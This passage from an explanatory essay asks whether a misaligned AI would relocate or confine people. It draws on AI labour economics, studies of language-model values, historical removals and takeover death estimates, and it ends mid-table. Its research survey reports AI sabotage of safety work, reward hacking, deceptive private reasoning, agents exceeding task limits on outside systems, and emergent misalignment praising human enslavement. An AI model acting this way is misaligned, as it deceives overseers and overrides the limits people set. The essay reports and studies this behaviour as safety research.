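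Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may live well but control a shrinking part of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is growing, in part because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. On the river plain, a computing company might offer landlords ten times the current rent. If every landlord accepted, the tenants would have to leave, even though everyone had obeyed the law. They would be in the same position as the mobile-home residents in Kentucky.

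Some economists reply that people will always have work because of *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can draw up 100 building plans or check 100 pumps in an hour, and a person can draw up 1 plan or check 10 pumps. The AI gives up one plan for each pump it checks, while the person gives up only a tenth of a plan, so both gain if the person checks pumps and the AI draws up plans.

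The principle guarantees that a trade exists, but it sets no minimum wage. The person saves the AI six minutes by checking ten pumps. If AI time costs $1 an hour, nobody will pay the person more than 10 cents an hour. *On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that comparative advantage doesn't ensure enough jobs or a wage above any particular level. It compares workers to horses, which could still pull carts after the car arrived, though in many cases their work no longer covered the cost of their feed.

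The same AI that lowers wages may raise the price of food. The world has roughly 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. At the solar yield used earlier, panels on that much land would produce about 480 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day. If AIs paid 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the land would earn $24 a day before the cost of the panels. A person paid 10 cents an hour would earn $2.40 by working all 24 hours. A comment on *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that if AIs are perfect substitutes for people and need fewer resources, the resources that keep people alive would be better used to produce more AI labour.

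The reply in that discussion is that AIs are far from certain to be a perfect substitute for people. An AI can beat people at a narrow task without being able to do their whole job, and people might prefer a human nurse or priest. Barnett's 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers the case in which AI can replace people in every kind of work. He notes that wages have so far risen alongside automation, but thinks AI of this kind might break the pattern. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, describes three views, in which AI hollows out jobs, reshapes them gradually or creates new ones, and says all three could happen at once. Rising wages would not rule out a later fall. In a simple projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

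Low wages need not mean poverty, though. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, accept that full automation could push wages below what a person needs to live on, but expect most people to be much better off because they would have other income, such as returns on investments. On the plain, a farmer who owns his land could become rich from the same offers that force his tenants out, or he could refuse every offer and stay.

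This works only as long as governments protect property and support people who own nothing. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have treated citizens fairly well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines has less reason to defend a tenant, or eventually a farmer whose land those companies want. People could still vote for rent controls or a ban on building over farmland, but AI companies would have more money to spend on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Making each AI do what its owner wants would not solve this, since the owners compete with one another.

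People who can no longer afford the plain would look for somewhere cheaper, often on land that AIs don't want. In the earlier example, housing people took 10 units on the mild coast and 16 on the frozen plateau. An AI that relocates people covers those costs itself, but people who have been priced out must pay them through rent and living expenses. Someone with an income of 8 can't afford either place.

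## What present AI systems show about such motives

No published experiment appears to test directly whether an AI system has a motive to move people or keep them apart. The nearest evidence comes from *language models*, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have asked these models to choose whose lives to save, and have trained some of them to misbehave in one narrow way to see what else changed. Neither kind of study compares a model's aversion to displacing people (D in the inequality above) with its aversion to their deaths (W).

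### Trading lives between countries

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for consistent values in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and showed a model two at a time. The model had to say which it would prefer by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers then gave each event *x* an average utility μₓ and a spread σₓ, chosen so that this formula matched the model's choices as closely as possible:

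P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the difference between two utilities into a probability. If the utilities are equal, the model should pick each event half the time. The formula fitted larger models better. The largest models had circular preferences, such as x over y, y over z and z over x, in fewer than 1 percent of the triples tested.

To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people saved, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

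U(N) = a ln N + b

One Japanese life then has utility b_J, and the number of American lives with the same utility is

N = exp((b_J − b_US) / a_US)

For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, this came to roughly 10. Such numbers are fragile because they depend exponentially on the utility gap. If a_US is 1, a gap of 2.3 gives 10 American lives, but a gap half that size gives only about 3.

Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* used a similar method to compare how other models value lives by race and sex, and found only one model that was roughly egalitarian. So unequal rankings aren't unique to GPT-4o, but they could still come from the method.

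In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell suspected that forcing a choice had created the preference. They had GPT-4o compare every pair of 11 countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, and got a hierarchy much like the original. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it every time.

Another critic reran the original test with its published code, then reworded it so that each option also stated who would die. The answers implied that one Japanese life was worth 6.2 American lives with the original wording and 1.7 with the new one. *Utility Engineering*'s first author replied that the question was meant to ask which news would be better to hear, not whom to rescue. He accepted that models have no single utility function.

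These results undermine the ratio of 10 to 1, but they don't show that GPT-4o values all lives equally. A model trained to avoid favouritism might pick "No preference" whenever it could, even if it would favour some lives when forced to choose. Even a real ranking of lives by country wouldn't show that an AI would relocate anyone. At most, it might suggest whose land the AI would take first, if the AI were less reluctant to displace people whose lives it ranked lower.

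Mazeika and colleagues also scored events by how much power each would give an AI, separating coercive power, which depends on physical force, from power that doesn't. More capable models tended to disfavour events that would give them coercive power, though there were exceptions. Clearing the river plain against the inhabitants' will would normally take force, so this is weak evidence against present models wanting to do it. But an AI that dislikes force might still not mind people losing their homes, and it could displace them without force by letting their wells run dry, as in the earlier example.

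### Whether stated values affect behaviour

A model's answers also depend on the task it is doing. For *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models. They sometimes asked the question on its own and sometimes made it part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

In the part of the study that covered 50 outcomes, the broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings. The exchange rates between outcomes were much less stable. For the median pair, the highest rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, varied the most. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where that death could occur.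 It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

If attitudes to relocation vary in the same way, a model might always rank death as worse than displacement but be inconsistent about how much worse, which could change what it does. In the earlier example, the land added 100 to the AI's score, moving people subtracted 10 and killing them subtracted 2. Suppose W is 200 and the AI minds displacement a quarter as much as death, so D is 50. It moves people, for a score of 40. If the ratio of D to W is 2.47 times larger in another context and W is still 200, D is about 124. Moving people then scores −34, and the AI leaves them alone. Nobody knows which of the tested contexts, if any, would resemble running an industrial expansion.

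The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* applies the forced-choice method to newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In the questions about countries, the model chooses which of two it would rather see gain influence, and which it trusts more to be a force for good. The method drops refusals, so it could still produce a ranking for a model that declined most comparisons. Influence is also different from territory, so a model could prefer that a country gain influence without preferring that anyone live somewhere else.

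Another problem is that a model may state a preference and then not act on it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven models. The fitted rankings correctly predicted about 94 percent of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Other models judged the work without seeing which outcome was at stake.

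| Comparison | How often the first won |
|---|---|
| Work for an outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Work after an instruction to try hard, against work without one | 76.8% |
| Work for a harmful cause, against work with no cause attached | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the judges could recognise better work when there was any. The third suggests that models respond to whether a cause is plainly harmful, even though their own finer rankings of causes make no difference to their work. A model might therefore do worse work on a project openly described as a mass eviction, but the quality of its work might not depend on where the evicted people ended up.

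This experiment tests effort, but an AI deciding what to do with the river plain would be choosing between plans. A preference could affect that choice without making the AI work harder. The evidence on choices is mixed. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and some of their refusals. In *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, fitted rankings predicted between 62 and 88 percent of new choices, depending on the model. But rewording borderline requests to fit a model's preferred values generally did not change whether it refused them.

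### Models that misbehave

Hostile aims are easier to find in models that researchers have deliberately trained on bad behavior. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a small set of examples) to write code with security flaws without disclosing them. When they asked it a selected set of open questions unrelated to code, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. Some included the claim that AIs should enslave humans.

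Enslaving people implies confining them rather than killing them, since slaves have to be alive and can't be free to leave. But enslavement is mainly about who obeys whom, and an AI could favor it without having any view on where people should live.

Later studies have found similar behaviour in other models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models fine-tuned narrowly on medicine, finance or sports each answered 168 unrelated prompts eight times. Their rates of misaligned answers were 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the rate depends heavily on the questions, so a result of 30 percent doesn't mean a model is hostile 30 percent of the time.

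Nobody appears to have sorted these answers by what the AI would do with people. An example in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) recommends "absolute censorship to limit cultural and political diversity", which would control people without moving them. The three models fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sports gave 1,191 misaligned answers in total. Counting how many mention killing, confinement or expulsion would be an easy first step.

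Many of these answers may be role-play. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied patterns of internal activity that seem to represent types of character. Strengthening a single pattern in a normal model produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these patterns and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

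Owain Evans, who co-wrote *Emergent Misalignment*, similarly thinks that fine-tuning can change which character a model plays (interview with Qureshi, 2026). In one experiment, his team trained a model on 90 harmless facts about an unnamed person, such as his favourite soup and composer. The facts fitted Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify as him. When asked about politics, it talked about reclaiming territory for Germany. This is the clearest territorial aim in any of these studies, but it is Hitler's aim, which the model had learned about in its earlier training.

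Role-play can still cause harm if the model has tools. Evans describes a model that Anthropic trained to cheat on coding tasks. When the company used it on a real codebase for safety research, the model tried to sabotage the work. Anthropic also found cases in which a model reasoned privately that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful. An AI with this reward-seeking motive, described earlier, would be more likely to move people out of a few streets than out of a region.

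A lack of hostile answers also doesn't show that a model is safe. Evans's team trained a model on poisonous recipes for seafood dishes and normal recipes for everything else. It gave sensible advice on making money quickly, but when asked about making money in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. Similarly, a model might give acceptable answers about resettlement in every context researchers tried and bad ones in a context they missed.

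In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating at coding tasks. None of its answers were misaligned by their main measure, but an internal pattern they associated with a toxic character had become more active.

Another problem with these tests is that they check for malicious answers, and a moderately misaligned AI might never sound hostile. It could describe moving a million people off a plain as a sensible improvement in land use, and the tests would probably miss it.

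In several incidents in 2026, AI agents that laboratories were testing acted on outside organisations' systems without authorisation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the agents in one of these cases seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their test was scored. They exceeded the limits of a task in order to do well at it, which is not evidence of any aims concerning land or populations. The case does fit the idea that an AI would be more likely to displace people as a means to another goal than as a goal in itself.

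### What developers report

A *system card* is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, includes a test of the model's preferences. According to Trhlik and colleagues, the preferences shifted substantially depending on who asked and how, and the test covered one family of models and a narrow scenario about welfare. The developer's own results are therefore no stronger evidence that models have a fixed set of values than the academic results are.

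Anthropic also places the values Claude expresses on scales, such as one from emotional warmth to rigour, and compares the results across models and languages. This can show that one model is warmer than another, but a warmer model wouldn't necessarily protect anyone's home, as in the earlier flood example.

Anthropic has published a constitution for Claude, which Evans says runs to 100 pages. It describes the character the company is aiming for, but it doesn't show whether training produced that character.

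### An experiment that would test concern for homes

Concerns about whether people survive, what they consent to and where they live usually lead to the same answer, so an experiment would have to vary them separately. Researchers could ask a model to plan a power station on a site where 1,000 villagers live. In every version, all the villagers would survive and live equally comfortably afterwards. The researchers would vary whether the villagers want to stay or leave, and whether the cheapest plan keeps them there or moves them.

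| What the model cares about | They stay and want to | They move and want to | They move but want to stay | They stay but want to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Consent | Accepts | Accepts | Objects | Objects |
| Ties to the place | Accepts | Objects | Objects | Accepts |

The last column would also test attitudes to segregation, if the plan kept the villagers in by putting a fence around them.

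To measure how much weight the model gives to avoiding forced relocation, the researchers could offer a more expensive plan that doesn't move the villagers against their will, and raise its price until the model stops choosing it. They would then repeat the test with a plan that would kill the villagers in place of the one that would move them. If the model would spend up to $50 million of the budget to avoid the forced move and up to $5 billion to avoid the deaths, it gives displacement a hundredth of the weight it gives death. A model that would spend heavily to prevent deaths but nothing to prevent evictions would have the values most likely to lead to relocation.

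The studies above suggest some precautions. The model should be able to express no preference, and refusals should count as results. The villagers should appear as a detail in a long planning document, so that researchers can see whether the model raises the matter unprompted. The document should also state that the law allows compulsory removal, because otherwise mere obedience to the law would look like concern for homes. With the four cases in the table, five prices, five contexts and 20 repetitions, this would take 2,000 plans per model, plus a similar test for deaths. Researchers could then repeat the experiment on models with emergent misalignment.

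A model might still recognise the test and behave better than usual. It would also be spending its client's money rather than giving up anything it wanted for itself. To measure a sacrifice by the model itself, researchers would first have to find something it was willing to work for. Zhou and Ackerman found that offering models the outcomes they had ranked highest did not improve the models' work.

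## What past removals of people and animals show

Present AI systems provide little evidence about whether a more powerful one would relocate people, so many writers reason from cases in which a stronger group dealt with a weaker one. Their most common examples are colonised peoples and farm animals.

### What the comparisons are meant to prove

Yudkowsky uses the European settlement of North America against the idea that comparative advantage would protect people from AI. He points out that Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the settlers than the land they lived on.

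Other writers use colonial history to argue against the hope that competing AIs would keep each other in check. European states fought one another for centuries and still divided up much of the world. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, gives the example of Africa, where they negotiated the borders among themselves. It also notes that Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztecs by allying with peoples the Aztecs ruled. But the essay collects only cases that ended in harm, so it can't show how common harm is. Rivalry also helped some peoples for a while. The Haudenosaunee, a confederacy of nations in what is now New York State, bargained with both Britain and France for decades, until France gave up its territory on the North American mainland in 1763. Rivalry between AIs might help people for much less time, since AIs might settle their disputes in weeks.

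The If Anyone Builds It page *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* compares people to horses. It says the horse population fell by more than 80 percent from its peak around 1910. Some of the remaining horses still did useful work, and others had owners who loved them. The page argues that AIs would soon have no use for people, so people would survive only if AIs felt affection for them. But people decide for themselves whether to have children, unlike horses, whose owners decide how many foals to breed. An AI that merely had no use for people would therefore not reduce their numbers unless it also took their land or food.

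Cattle survive because they are useful. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that one big reason people haven't taken cows apart is that nobody can yet turn the parts into something more useful. He adds that herds might collapse if lab-grown meat succeeds. Cattle are an example of segregation because farmers fence them in, but farmers also slaughter them, so being useful has protected the species but not individual animals.

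People keep a few animals in zoos because they value them. Soares doesn't rule out that some humans might survive in an alien zoo. People also relocate animals they value, such as elephants, but hardly anyone relocates the rats on a building site. In 2016 and 2017, the conservation organisation African Parks moved about 500 elephants from two reserves in Malawi to a third.

A reader's comment in The Argument objects that horses are a poor guide because people control them far more than they control most species. People would like to eliminate malaria-carrying mosquitoes, for example, but are nowhere near doing so. However, mosquitoes survive by being numerous, hard to find and quick to breed, and people are none of these. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* objects more broadly to Bostrom's parable about sparrows who plan to raise an owl as their servant, which implies that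 the owl will turn on them. Many other relationships between species are possible, including *mutualism*, in which both sides benefit, so the question is which one is most likely.

Animal examples can't settle whether an AI would relocate or segregate people, since anyone can pick the species that suits their case. Records of human removals are more useful because they often show why the stronger side acted as it did. Most of the people in the cases below survived, so the cases can't show how often a stronger group moves people instead of killing them or leaving them alone.

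### The removal of the Cherokees

In 1830, President Andrew Jackson signed the Indian Removal Act. Over the following decade, the United States expelled about 80,000 Native Americans from their homes in the east, according to *‘Unworthy Republic’ Takes an Unflinching Look at Indian Removal in the 1830s*, a book review that History News Network excerpted. *Cherokee Emigration* (2002) says the Cherokees were removed because a growing white population wanted land, there was gold in the Cherokee Nation, the states were asserting their rights, and Jackson firmly believed that Native people would be better off further west.

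In *Unworthy republic*, Saunt argues that the removal of Native people was not inevitable. Native people and many US citizens resisted the policy, and Congress passed it by a very thin margin. Southern slave owners supported it and helped drive Native people out because they wanted their land, and they brought in enslaved people because they wanted labour to work it.

The narrow vote helps explain why the government moved people instead of setting out to kill them all. A Congress that barely approved removal would probably have rejected open extermination. Officials also wanted the policy to look legal, so they obtained a treaty from a group of Cherokees who held no office in the Cherokee government, then enforced it against the whole nation.

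According to the National Park Service's *What Happened on the Trail of Tears*, a missionary doctor who travelled with the Cherokees estimated that over 4,000 died in the removal, nearly a fifth of the nation. Infants, children and the elderly suffered most. Nobody knows the true number, and *A Trail of 4,000 Tears* includes in the death toll people who died of famine and disease after they arrived.

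Deaths on this scale change the earlier inequality, which assumed that everyone survives the move. If a share *q* of the people die, moving them scores

G − M − D − qW

where G is the value of the land, M the cost of moving people, D how much the AI minds displacing them and W how much it minds their deaths. Take the earlier figures of G = 100 and M = 10, and an AI that doesn't mind displacing people at all. With W = 500, it would move them if everyone survived, for a score of 90. If a fifth died, the score would be −10 and it would leave them alone. If it could reduce deaths to 5 percent, the score would rise to 65 and it would move them after all. So an AI that minds deaths but not displacement becomes more likely to move people as it gets better at doing so safely.

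The government also budgeted $500,000 for removal but spent about $75 million, according to the review of Saunt's book. That is roughly $940 for each of the 80,000 people, if the spending total and the head count cover the same removals. An AI would probably plan better, but the cost of moving people against their will is evidently easy to underestimate.

### Where displaced people end up

One guess is that an AI would push people into regions it disfavours. The best quantitative test of whether humans have done this to each other is *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, *Science*, 2021). The paper compares the earliest documented lands of Native peoples in the contiguous United States with the lands that tribes hold today.

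The researchers drew on treaties, court records, government reports and tribal nations' own archives. These sources show, for example, that a third of the Cayuga, one of the Haudenosaunee nations, had to move from New York to Kansas in 1846. They mapped historical lands by county, counting the whole county if a tribe had territory in any part of it. For present-day lands, they used the Census Bureau's boundaries for reservations and other recognised tribal areas. They then compared the two sets of lands, mostly on features that change little over time.

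| Feature | Present-day lands compared with historical lands |
|---|---|
| Total area with at least one tribe | 93.9% smaller (7.01 million km² to 0.43 million km²) |
| Days a year above 100°F (38°C) | 1.8 more |
| Annual precipitation | 207 mm less, a fall of nearly 23% |
| Average wildfire hazard | No clear difference |
| Likelihood of lying over oil and gas | 19% lower |
| Elevation | Nearly 21% lower |
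| Ruggedness of terrain | 29% lower |
| Carbon in the soil | No clear difference |

About 42 percent of the tribes have no recognised land today. The rest have an average of 2.6 percent of their historical area, and the median is 0.4 percent. Counting whole counties probably exaggerates some of these losses, while gaps in the historical record hide others. The study also reports a reduction of 98.9 percent, calculated by adding up every tribe's territory separately. Many tribes used the same land, at the same or different times, so the historical total on that measure is nearly eight times the area they covered. This makes the 93.9 percent figure easier to interpret.

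Present-day tribal lands are hotter, drier and less likely to have oil beneath them than the historical lands, which fits the guess about disfavoured regions. But they are also lower and flatter, which usually makes farming easier. Farrell and colleagues caution that the historical lands were far larger and included high mountains, many of which now belong to the federal government. These differences in quality are small compared with the loss of area. On this evidence, the amount of land an AI would leave people is a bigger concern than its quality.

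The result for oil does not look deliberate. The first American oil well dates from 1859, so officials in the 1830s could not have been steering tribes away from oil. Some accidentally moved tribes toward it by sending many eastern nations to Oklahoma, where a disproportionate amount of oil and gas lies under tribal areas. Excluding those areas, present-day tribal lands are 24 percent less likely than historical tribal lands to lie over oil and gas. An AI would probably survey the ground first and make fewer mistakes like this.

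The study compares the land people had at the beginning with the land they had at the end, so it can't separate officials' choice of land for them from their later losses. By one common estimate, Native peoples lost 90 million acres under an 1887 law that divided reservations into private plots. An AI might also take more land later. If it moved the inhabitants of the river plain to a mild coast and then found a use for the coast, they would have to move again.

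The median distance between a tribe's historical and present-day lands in the study was 131 km, although the Modoc had to go about 2,565 km, from the Klamath Basin on the border of California and Oregon to Oklahoma. These figures cover every pairing of an old location with a new one, so they aren't the distances people walked. They suggest that a group can take most of a people's land without sending them far.

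### Dams, a military base, parks and homelands

Large dams are the closest match to the river plain, because a government wants a particular valley for water or power and has no quarrel with the people in it. The World Commission on Dams, an independent body that the World Bank and the World Conservation Union helped set up, estimated in 2000 that large dams had displaced 40 to 80 million people. The wide range suggests that many governments never counted the people displaced. *Dams and tribal land loss in the United States* argues that dams are also an overlooked cause of Native land loss, on top of the more than two billion acres that settlers and the federal government acquired from tribes.

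Governments had no reason to kill people who would leave under legal pressure, often for little or no compensation. But in Guatemala in 1982, soldiers and paramilitaries killed several hundred Maya Achi people from Río Negro, a community that had resisted leaving the site of the Chixoy dam. Guatemala was fighting a civil war, and the army accused the villagers of supporting the guerrillas. People who refuse to leave are harder to move, and a stronger side that cares little whether they die may kill them instead of leaving them alone.

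Between 1968 and 1973, Britain removed the whole population of the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean, usually put at 1,500 to 2,000 people, so that the United States could build a base on Diego Garcia. For security, Britain also cleared atolls more than 150 km from the base, emptying much more land than the base used. British officials described the islanders as temporary workers, partly to avoid scrutiny at the United Nations. The officials had no disfavoured region in mind for the islanders, most of whom ended up in Mauritius and the Seychelles, many in severe poverty.

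The anthropologist David Vine describes in *Island of Shame* (2009) how officials had the islanders' dogs killed before the last people left Diego Garcia. Both the people and the dogs were in the way of a military base. Officials were reluctant enough to kill people that they shipped them elsewhere, but they did not make the same effort for the dogs.

Conservation has also displaced people, though nobody has a reliable worldwide total. Historian Mark Spence's *Dispossessing the Wilderness* (1999) traces the American cases. Authorities at Yosemite National Park in California tolerated a Native village for decades, partly because its residents worked in the park and interested tourists. They later let only people with permanent government jobs stay, and destroyed the last houses in 1969. An AI that kept people as workers or specimens could similarly decide to remove them later.

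One of Yudkowsky's critics argues that if people can set aside parks, an AI could set aside Earth, which has only about 0.2 percent of the mass of the solar system's planets. Others reply that people mostly protect land they have little other use for. Farrell and colleagues note that American settlers at first saw much of what became federal land as empty and of little value. Yosemite suggests that even an AI that kept Earth as a park could evict the people who live there.

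A park also needs upkeep. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* considers removing people from cities and other places to preserve the present character of those places, and notes that walls and roofs would eventually collapse without maintenance. An AI that wanted to preserve a working town would therefore have a reason to keep the residents, unless its robots could do the repairs and it didn't think of the residents as part of the town.

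South Africa's *homelands* come closest to separation as an end in itself. Under apartheid, the government assigned Black South Africans, most of the population, to territories that covered about 13 percent of the country. The Surplus People Project, a group of researchers and activists, estimated in 1983 that the state had forcibly moved 3.5 million people since 1960, including people moved within cities or off white-owned farms. Nobody has a reliable count of the deaths that followed, but disease and malnutrition killed many children in the resettlement camps.

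South Africa's apartheid government wanted to keep Black people apart from white people, but it also wanted their labour. Killing them or sending them all away would have ruined the mines and farms, so the government let workers into white areas under a system of passes. This dependence gave Black workers some power, and their strikes helped to weaken apartheid. The land in the homelands set aside for Black people was mostly poor and overcrowded, although one homeland, Bophuthatswana, turned out to have some of the world's richest platinum deposits.

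### Would the same restraints apply to an AI?

In these cases, the stronger side preferred to move people rather than kill them for several reasons. An AI that had taken over might have few of these reasons.

| Restraint | Example | Would it restrain an AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Need for labour | Workers from the homelands | Only until robots could do the work |
| Law and outside opinion | The Cherokee treaty, the official description of the Chagos islanders | Only if someone could enforce the law or impose a penalty |
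| Conscience | Opposition to removal in Congress | Only if training had produced something similar |
| Fear of resistance | Governments that prefer buying people out to fighting them | Only while the AI was weak |

Past removers chose relocation in large part because of labour needs, law and resistance, though conscience also played a role. Only conscience could last once an AI no longer needed or feared people, so the historical cases are weak evidence that an AI would choose relocation.

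People who displaced others also shared most of their values with those they displaced. This made them compete for the same places, since a planter and a Cherokee farmer both wanted good soil. But it also made sympathy easier, and some American citizens fought removal on behalf of people they had never met. An AI with less human-like values might want fewer of the places where people live, and would then leave more people alone. Where it did want an inhabited place, it would have less sympathy to stop it from killing the inhabitants. Sharing fewer values with humans therefore makes an AI less likely to relocate them in both cases.

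The people who carried out past removals also could not remake the environment. They had no way to build artificial habitats, so however badly they treated people, they had to send them somewhere with breathable air and usually some soil and water. If an AI's industry was ruining the outdoors, moving people a short distance would not protect them. The AI would have to build shelters, spare much more of the planet or let people die. No government has moved a whole people into enclosed habitats, so history offers little evidence about how well they would live there.

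The ability to remake the environment could also save lives. Whooping cough killed many Cherokee children on the journey, and an AI with good medicine could prevent such deaths. It could have housing ready before anyone set out, which the American government did not do. The calculation above suggests that fewer deaths would make an AI that cared about them more willing to move people, including some it would otherwise have left at home.

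Some people in these cases escaped or later won something back. About 1,000 Cherokees in Tennessee and North Carolina avoided the roundup. They gained recognition in 1866, according to the National Park Service, and their descendants still live in North Carolina as the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians. After apartheid ended, South Africa passed a law in 1994 that let people claim back land they had lost. These outcomes depended on the Cherokees being able to hide from soldiers in the hills and South Africans being able to replace their government. People could do neither under an AI that could watch everyone and could not be voted out.

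## Expert estimates and written scenarios

A few people have estimated how many humans would die if misaligned AIs took over. None gives a probability that the survivors would be moved or confined, so their figures can only put an upper limit on how common relocation might be.

### Greenblatt's calculation

The most detailed estimate is in Greenblatt's September 2025 essay for Redwood Research. Assuming a takeover, he guesses that about 50 percent of people now alive would die and that human extinction is about 25 percent likely. The 50 percent is an average across possible takeovers, from those that kill nobody to those that kill everyone.

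He considers three causes of death. An AI might kill people to win or keep power, as a by-product of industrial expansion, or because it wants them dead. For industrial expansion, he works out how likely it is that something would protect people:

1. He puts the chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive at perhaps 85 percent. It might care slightly about them, or someone else might reward it for sparing them.
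2. He thinks there is about a 20 percent chance that a small motive isn't enough, for instance because the AI is too impatient to accept a month's delay. (He adds in the Redwood Research essay that most kinds of impatience would also make an AI less interested in taking over.) This leaves 0.85 × 0.80, or 68 percent.
3. There is perhaps a 30 percent chance that the motive is large, meaning that the AI would give up more than a thousandth of its resources. This reduces the 20 percent to about 15, and 0.85 × 0.85 is 72 percent.

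Some AIs might also not want to expand quickly, which would make human survival slightly more likely. He therefore puts the chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity at about 25 percent, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. He estimates that expansion kills about 30 percent of people on average across all takeovers.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
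|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 30% |
| Winning or keeping power | 5% | 25% |
| A wish to kill people | 4% | About 7% |
| All three, if independent | 22% | 51% |
| Greenblatt's totals | 25% | 50% |

The 7 percent is inferred from Greenblatt's estimates. He gives an 8 percent chance that an AI's wish to kill causes many deaths, including a 4 percent chance of extinction. His figures for expansion imply that a disaster short of extinction kills about 70 percent of people, and the table uses the same share here.

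The parts add up to his totals, allowing for rounding, only if the causes are independent. They may not be, since an AI that kills freely to gain power would probably also let people die during its expansion. If the causes overlapped completely, the chance of extinction would be only 15 percent and the average share killed about 30 percent.

The total also depends heavily on the 85 percent. In a comment, Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would be slightly kind at roughly 50 percent and says that trade matters more. If kindness and trade are independent, trade has to provide a motive about 70 percent of the time for the two together to reach 85 percent. Rejecting the trade arguments leaves 0.50 × 0.85, or about 43 percent, and raises the chance that expansion kills a large share of people from about 25 percent to nearly 60 percent.

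Several commenters think Greenblatt underestimates the deaths from the takeover itself. He compares a takeover to a coup, which usually kills a small share of a country's people. One critic answers that coup leaders want people to rule over and an AI would not. Greenblatt replies that rulers who live off mineral wealth also need very few citizens. He questions whether killing 90 percent of people would give an AI much better chances than killing 30 percent. This matters for relocation because an AI that wins without mass killing has far more people left to house.

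### Rougher guesses from 2023

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano estimated about a 50 percent chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths. Greenblatt estimated a 50 percent chance that the AI would kill more than 99 percent of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone, which makes extinction about 33 percent likely. In a later edit, he lowered the chance of more than 99 percent dying to perhaps 20 percent. He called the original figures "extremely rough".

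His definitions changed too. In 2023, he did not count an AI as killing people if it let everyone live out a normal lifespan but then allowed civilisation to end. In 2025, he counted a takeover as causing extinction if it led to every human being dead within 300 years. An AI that moved everyone to comfortable reserves and prevented them from having children would therefore have killed nobody under the 2023 definition but caused extinction under the 2025 one.

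In response to the 2025 essay, Soares stressed that he and Greenblatt agree that a rogue superintelligence would at best reduce humanity to "something like zoo animals". A zoo is a form of segregation, but Soares gives no probability for it. The closest he comes is in the 2023 thread, where he assigns a "low probability" to humanity being confined to the solar system and held forever at a low level of technology. He also says he hasn't tried to work out which small future people might get, because losing the rest of the universe matters much more to him.

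### How many people could be moved and survive

Greenblatt's figures imply that, on average, at most about half of the people now alive could be moved and survive. The real share could be far smaller, because survivors of a takeover might stay at home, live somewhere else, live in shelters or agree to become uploads. An AI that moved one-fifth of the survivors would relocate 10 percent of humanity, and one that moved four-fifths would relocate 40 percent. These percentages exclude people who die during a move, who are already counted among the deaths.

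The limit is tighter if we assume that every AI with a large motive leaves everyone at home, which it could easily do on Greenblatt's estimates of the resources needed. Such AIs account for 30 percent of takeovers. In about 42 percent more, an AI with a small motive spares people from industrial expansion. If the takeover itself kills a quarter of people in those cases and the AI moves all the survivors, the average share of humanity relocated across all takeovers is 0.42 × 0.75, or about 32 percent.

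Even this estimate could be too low or too high. An AI with a strong motive might still choose shelters if it cared only about survival, and a patient AI with a weak motive might spare Earth.

### Would remote populations survive?

People might also survive because an AI didn't bother to kill them. This was a common argument in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included experts on AI and other risks, and *superforecasters*, who have a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. Rose Hadshar, who wrote a summary with the institute, gives these median forecasts for AI:

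| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
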